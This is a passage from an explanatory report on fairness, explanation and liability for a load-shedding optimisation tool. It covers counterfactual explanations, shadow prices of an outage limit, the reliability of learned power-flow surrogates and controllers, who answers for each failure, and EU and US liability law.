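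Compensation also cannot make up for some harms. Paying afterward does not help a person whose ventilator has stopped, and the tenth outage in a winter may do much more than ten times the harm of the first. In the *CHEZ* case, the Court of Justice gave weight to the offensive and stigmatizing effect of treating a whole district differently. A payment would not necessarily remove that effect, particularly if residents never agreed to the arrangement.

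Equal outages are not enough either, since an hour without power can be harmless on one feeder and dangerous on another. A sensible company would first protect people who depend on electricity for medical reasons, then limit how often any feeder loses power, and let the tool minimize costs within those limits. Compensation could cover the remaining differences. Without a scheme that actually pays, the five-outage limit is much easier to defend than the lowest-cost plan, even though it costs 300,000 euros more.

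## Explaining a result and settling who answers for it

Suppose the company adopts the limit of five outages per feeder. In a winter with ten shortages, feeders A and B now lose power five times each, and feeder C never does. Residents of A may still ask why C keeps its power, and the regulator may ask why the limit is five and not four.

The company can explain four parts of the result. The first is the objective function and its weights, which here are the three values of lost load. The second is the binding constraints, the limits that the plan has reached and that prevent a cheaper one. The third is the input data describing the network at the time, such as the size of the shortage. The fourth is the counterfactual, the smallest change in the weights, limits or data that would have led to a different plan.

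### What each audience needs

In *Explainable Optimization*, Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model's owner, its operator, the people it affects and the body that oversees it. They argue that access to the mathematics is not in itself an explanation. A shadow price, the change in the best cost when a limit moves by one unit, helps an analyst, but a nurse learns little from it about why she got a particular shift.

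| Audience | Typical question | What would answer it for the load-shedding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner: the company's planners | Does the formula reflect what we want? | The objective function, the source of each value, and the cost of other limits |
| Operator: the dispatcher | Will this plan still work if the shortage grows? | The binding constraints and how much load is left to cut |
| Affected party: a resident | Why us, and what would change it? | The ranking of the feeders, the limit, and a counterfactual that residents can act on |
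| Oversight body: a regulator or auditor | Did the company apply its own fairness rule? | Outages by district, and the cost of stricter and looser limits |

The paper calls for research and does not test such explanations on real residents. It also suggests accepting a slightly less optimal plan that people can follow, which is another argument for rotating outages in a published order.

### The smallest change that alters the result

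Without the limit, the tool always disconnects feeder A unless A's value of lost load rises from 4,000 euros to at least B's 6,000. At exactly 6,000, disconnecting A or B would cost the same, so at least one of the best plans would leave A fully connected. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* calls this a weak counterfactual. Just above 6,000, every best plan would leave A fully connected, which makes that value a strong counterfactual. The distinction matters to residents because, if plans tie, the solver may still disconnect A, perhaps only because A comes first in the data.

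*Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) adds a relative type of counterfactual explanation, which only requires a plan that has the desired property and costs about as much as the original best plan. For linear problems, finding such an explanation takes about as long as solving the original problem.

The strong counterfactual is embarrassing for the company. If households offer a fixed share of their income to avoid an outage, as in the earlier calculation, A's value reaches 6,000 only when incomes there rise by half. The company would have to tell residents that the tool would have spared them if they earned 50% more. Aydın and colleagues warn that explanations based on things people cannot change offer them no remedy and may turn them against the system. However, a regulator could learn more from this explanation about income than from the whole formula.

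With the limit at five, A's value would have to rise above 8,000 before every best plan spared it. A change in the limit is much more useful to residents, because they can campaign for a limit of four, which would give A one fewer outage.

Finding a counterfactual for a network with hundreds of switches requires a special method, though three feeders do not. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) study decisions that must be expressed as whole numbers, such as whether to open a relief depot in a region. They prove that finding a counterfactual is generally even harder than solving the original problem, because even checking a proposed change requires solving an optimization problem again. Their exact methods took up to a few hours on test problems with 40 items.

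An approximate method is much faster. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, consider a district that asks why it did not get a health-care facility. They train a decision tree to predict which changes would alter the outcome, then check the candidates with a solver. On 125 test problems, the median time fell from 989 seconds to 21, and the median change it found was less than 3% larger than the exact method's. But in 13 other problems it found no counterfactual, although the exact method did. A company that relies on the fast method should therefore not tell residents that no change would have helped them just because its search found none.

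Another option is to rank the input data by their influence on the plan. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) notes that such methods are common in machine learning but rare in optimization.

### The shadow price of the outage limit

Re-solving the load-shedding problem with different limits gives these results:

| Limit per feeder | Outages on A, B, C | Lowest cost | Compared with a limit of five |
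|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No possible plan | | |
| 4 | 4, 4, 2 | 1.68 million euros | 180,000 more |
| 5 | 5, 5, 0 | 1.50 million euros | |
| 6 | 6, 4, 0 | 1.44 million euros | 60,000 less |

Raising the limit to six lets the tool move one outage from B to A, which saves 180,000 − 120,000 = 60,000 euros. Lowering it to four has a larger effect. Five is the lowest limit at which A and B can cover all ten shortages, so at four each must give up an outage, and only C has room for them. Those two outages cost 480,000 euros on C instead of 300,000 on A and B, so the total rises by 180,000.

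If *L* is the limit, the lowest cost in euros is

- 2,400,000 − 180,000 × *L* for limits of four and five;
- 1,800,000 − 60,000 × *L* for limits from five to ten.

The two lines meet at five, so that point has no single shadow price. If a solver treats the problem as continuous, any figure from 60,000 to 180,000 is valid. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, found the same kind of ambiguity in a standard test problem, where three solvers found the same best cost but returned different shadow prices.

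Whole-number problems cause more trouble because, strictly speaking, they have no shadow prices. When Fellahi tried to get one from six software packages, five returned an error or nothing, and the sixth returned zero, which an analyst could easily read as proof that a limit has no effect on the result. Allowing fractional decisions produces a shadow price, but it can mislead. In Fellahi's example of assigning tasks to production lines, this method valued one more unit of capacity on a line at 0.5, but adding the unit and solving again saved 2. The safest approach is to change the limit in each direction and solve again each time.

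A regulator should therefore ask for both figures. A company that reports only the 60,000 euros makes a stricter limit appear to cost a third of what it does. A company that opposes a stricter limit will presumably quote the 180,000 euros, which is correct but leaves out that the money spares A and B one outage each. Both figures also depend on the survey used to estimate the values of lost load.

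### An explanation for a resident of district A

The company could write:

> Your district lost power in five of last winter's ten shortages because it had the lowest estimated outage cost. We cut power first to the districts with the lowest estimates, up to five times each. The estimates are partly based on what households said they would pay to avoid an outage. With a limit of four, your district would have had one fewer outage. You can ask us to review the limit or the estimate.

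The first sentence states the objective, its source and the binding constraint, and the second gives a counterfactual and a remedy. The explanation omits the shadow price because a resident has little use for it. The company can publish the figures for all districts on the public page that the Blueprint's notice principle calls for.

### When a neural network replaces part of the calculation

When a solver runs to the end, its solution satisfies every constraint in its model, and an engineer can calculate what any alternative would have cost. A neural network that estimates power flows produces an answer without an explanation, and that answer may be inaccurate or physically impossible.

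The size of the error depends heavily on conditions. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares learned methods for deciding how much each power plant should produce. On a 118-node power network, a plain neural network's error in plant output was 0.306% in ordinary conditions and 87.063% when the power network was heavily loaded and congested. Training with penalties for broken constraints did not prevent such failures. Only two methods kept violations low, and both correct the neural network's answer with conventional optimization.

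This was a harsh test because the operating limits changed too, and only the two correcting methods received the new limits. But limits also change in real emergencies, such as when a line fails.

On the full alternating-current problem for a 300-node network, the correction failed in 108 of 1,000 cases. It took about 1.6 seconds per case, compared with 0.02 seconds for the uncorrected method. That is fast enough to plan the next hour but not to stop a grid from collapsing within seconds. A plan's low cost also doesn't show that it is safe. On a simplified 300-node problem, linear regression came within 0.003% of the best cost but broke network limits.

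Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested for a less obvious fault, in which a system's answer changes when the same grid is described differently, for example by splitting one device into two entries with the same total. All 17 systems failed at least six of the thirteen tests. Fifteen of them had random, untrained weights, so the result is stronger evidence about common designs than about finished products. The tolerance was also very strict, though every system still failed at least four tests with a tolerance a thousand times looser. In a separate experiment with trained models on a 500-node grid, every prediction evaluated broke a physical equation or limit.

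Learned approximations can do well on narrower tasks. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) used one to predict voltages in a local distribution grid with many electric cars and heat pumps. The typical error was below 0.12 volts and the largest was at most 0.5 volts, about 0.2% of Europe's standard 230-volt supply. The test covered only one demanding scenario, so an operator would still need to test others.

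Random testing can miss the worst cases. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained neural networks to choose which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high, then searched for conditions in which these choices would cut off the most load. In all twelve combinations of grid and neural network, the search found a case that cut off more load than any of 100 random samples, from about 15% more to 3.6 times as much. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed something worse.

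The usual safeguard, a full calculation on the final plan, can miss errors that lead to unfair outages. Suppose the company rotates outages and it is C's turn, but the neural network wrongly predicts that disconnecting C would overload a line, so the tool selects A instead. The full calculation confirms that disconnecting A is safe, so nobody notices the error, and residents of A have an extra outage because of a wrong prediction. To catch this, the company has to run the full calculation on the best rejected plan as well.

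### When a trained controller makes the decision

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can fail abruptly in conditions it rarely met in training. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on a simulated 14-node grid. After a forced line outage, the controller kept the grid running for only about 50 of a possible 200 steps on average. Malik then added a check that simulates every proposed action and blocks those that would overload a line. The controller lasted longer, but the check often had to intervene. A two-level controller with the same check kept the grid running for all 200 steps and needed few corrections. This was a small simulator study, but the check is sensible for any controller if there is time to run it.

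Explaining a particular decision is harder because the controller never compared the alternatives. An engineer can simulate the same moment with other actions and report what would have happened. The simulation can show whether the controller's action was good, but not why the controller took it.

None of these checks covers how outages fall across districts, so the operator also has to enforce the outage limit outside the controller.

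### Who answers for which failure

*Being Accountable is Smart* defines accountability for AI in power grids in terms of named responsible parties, recorded decisions and monitoring during operation. It deliberately leaves out explainability, partly because models that people can follow tend to perform worse. That may be true of a demand forecast, but it is a poor reason not to explain the rule that selects a feeder, since that rule consists of three numbers and a limit.

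For the load-shedding tool, a reasonable division would be:

| Party | Answers for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The code, the trained models and honest information about their limits | The forecast fails in severe cold, and the vendor never tested it there |
| Operator: the network company | The choice of tool, the data, the checks and the way staff use it | The list of protected feeders is out of date |
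| Control-room engineer | Live decisions, within the time, training and authority available | The engineer approves a plan despite a clear overload warning |
| Body that approved the objective | The values of lost load, the limits and the resulting pattern of outages | Feeder A goes off ten times because the formula works as intended |

An engineer who has thirty seconds to approve a plan and sees no outage history cannot reasonably answer for the tenth disconnection of the same district, even though the engineer acted last and is the easiest person to blame. That responsibility belongs to whoever approved the objective, which could be the company's board, a regulator or a city council.

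Often nobody has formally approved the values in the tool's objective. An engineer typed them in years ago, and they became policy because the software kept using them. In that case the company's management should answer for them. To prevent this, the approving body should see the expected outages per feeder under at least two objectives before it signs, because most board members will not recognize the pattern of outages from a formula alone.

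Some failures have several causes. If a forecast fails in severe cold, the vendor may have tested it badly and the company may have skipped its own test. The contract should state who tests which conditions and who pays if the tests were inadequate.

### Claims for compensation in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

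The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Under its recitals, purely financial loss or discrimination is not enough by itself, so residents of feeder A could not use it to claim for ten unfair outages. The family of a patient who died when a ventilator lost power might have a claim if a software defect caused the disconnection. The vendor is the obvious defendant, but the network company may also count as a manufacturer if it had the tool designed for its own use.

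Electricity has long counted as a product under EU law. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable for appliances destroyed by excessive voltage. The law applies less clearly to an outage, because a customer who receives no electricity has arguably not received a defective product.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims against operators therefore still depend on national law, which can limit compensation. In Germany, for example, a network operator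 that was only slightly negligent owes each connected customer at most 5,000 euros for damaged property.

### Limits on utility liability in the US

American utilities often have stronger protection from liability. State commissions approve their tariffs, which set the terms on which they supply customers. Many tariffs rule out compensation for interruptions unless the utility was grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct.

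Courts have further limited utilities' liability. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a tenant's claim against a utility over a fall on a dark staircase during the 1977 blackout. It did so even though the utility had been grossly negligent, because the landlord, not the tenant, was the utility's customer for the staircase lighting. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), the California Supreme Court barred a negligence suit over deliberate power shutoffs to prevent wildfires because the suit would interfere with the state commission's supervision of the shutoffs.

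The Texas Supreme Court held in 2023 that the state's grid operator has sovereign immunity. In 2025, it rejected nuisance claims against local utilities over the load shedding of February 2021 but let customers try again to plead gross negligence. Residents like those on feeder A therefore have a limited chance to sue. They could argue that the company knew it was cutting off the same district every time and ignored the danger, but they would need the company's own records to prove it.

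### The record an operator should keep

The Act's documentation duties apply to few optimization tools, so for most operators this record would be voluntary.

| Item | What it would reveal if the tool went wrong |
|---|---|
| Every version of the objective function and constraints, with dates | Whether someone changed a weight or dropped a limit before the problem began |
| The approval of the objective, with the alternatives considered | Whether anyone knew about the pattern of outages and accepted it |
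| The source and date of each value of lost load | Whether the figures were old, or reflected income more than harm |
| The inputs to each run, including the forecast and the list of protected feeders | Whether the tool worked from wrong information |
| The versions and settings of the solver and trained models | Whether an update changed the result, and whether an engineer can reproduce it |
| The selected plan, its binding constraints and the best rejected plans | Whether a fairer plan was available at nearly the same cost |
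| Full calculations for the selected plan and the best rejected one | Whether a learned approximation approved an unsafe plan or wrongly ruled out a better one |
| Approvals, overrides and the time available for each | Whether the engineer had a real chance to intervene |
| The actual switching times and the load disconnected | Whether the fault lay in the plan or in the equipment that carried it out |
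| A running count of outages by feeder, with the number of households | Whether one district was bearing most of the burden |
| Complaints and the explanations residents received | Whether the company had been warned, and whether its explanations matched the facts |
| The vendor's stated limits, test results and update notices | Whether the vendor had warned of the failure, or the operator used the tool outside its limits |

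The running count is the cheapest item and probably the most valuable, because the company would see the problem on feeder A by the third or fourth shortage, in time to change the plan.

The operator should store the record separately from the tool, so that an update or a crash cannot erase it. Keeping most items for ten years is sensible, because a manufacturer's liability under the revised directive usually ends ten years after the product goes on the market. Personal details, such as the names of households with medical equipment, need stricter access controls and earlier deletion.

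Once a year, someone who did not build the tool should pick a past outage, reproduce the tool's decision from the record, and write a two-sentence explanation for the district that lost power.
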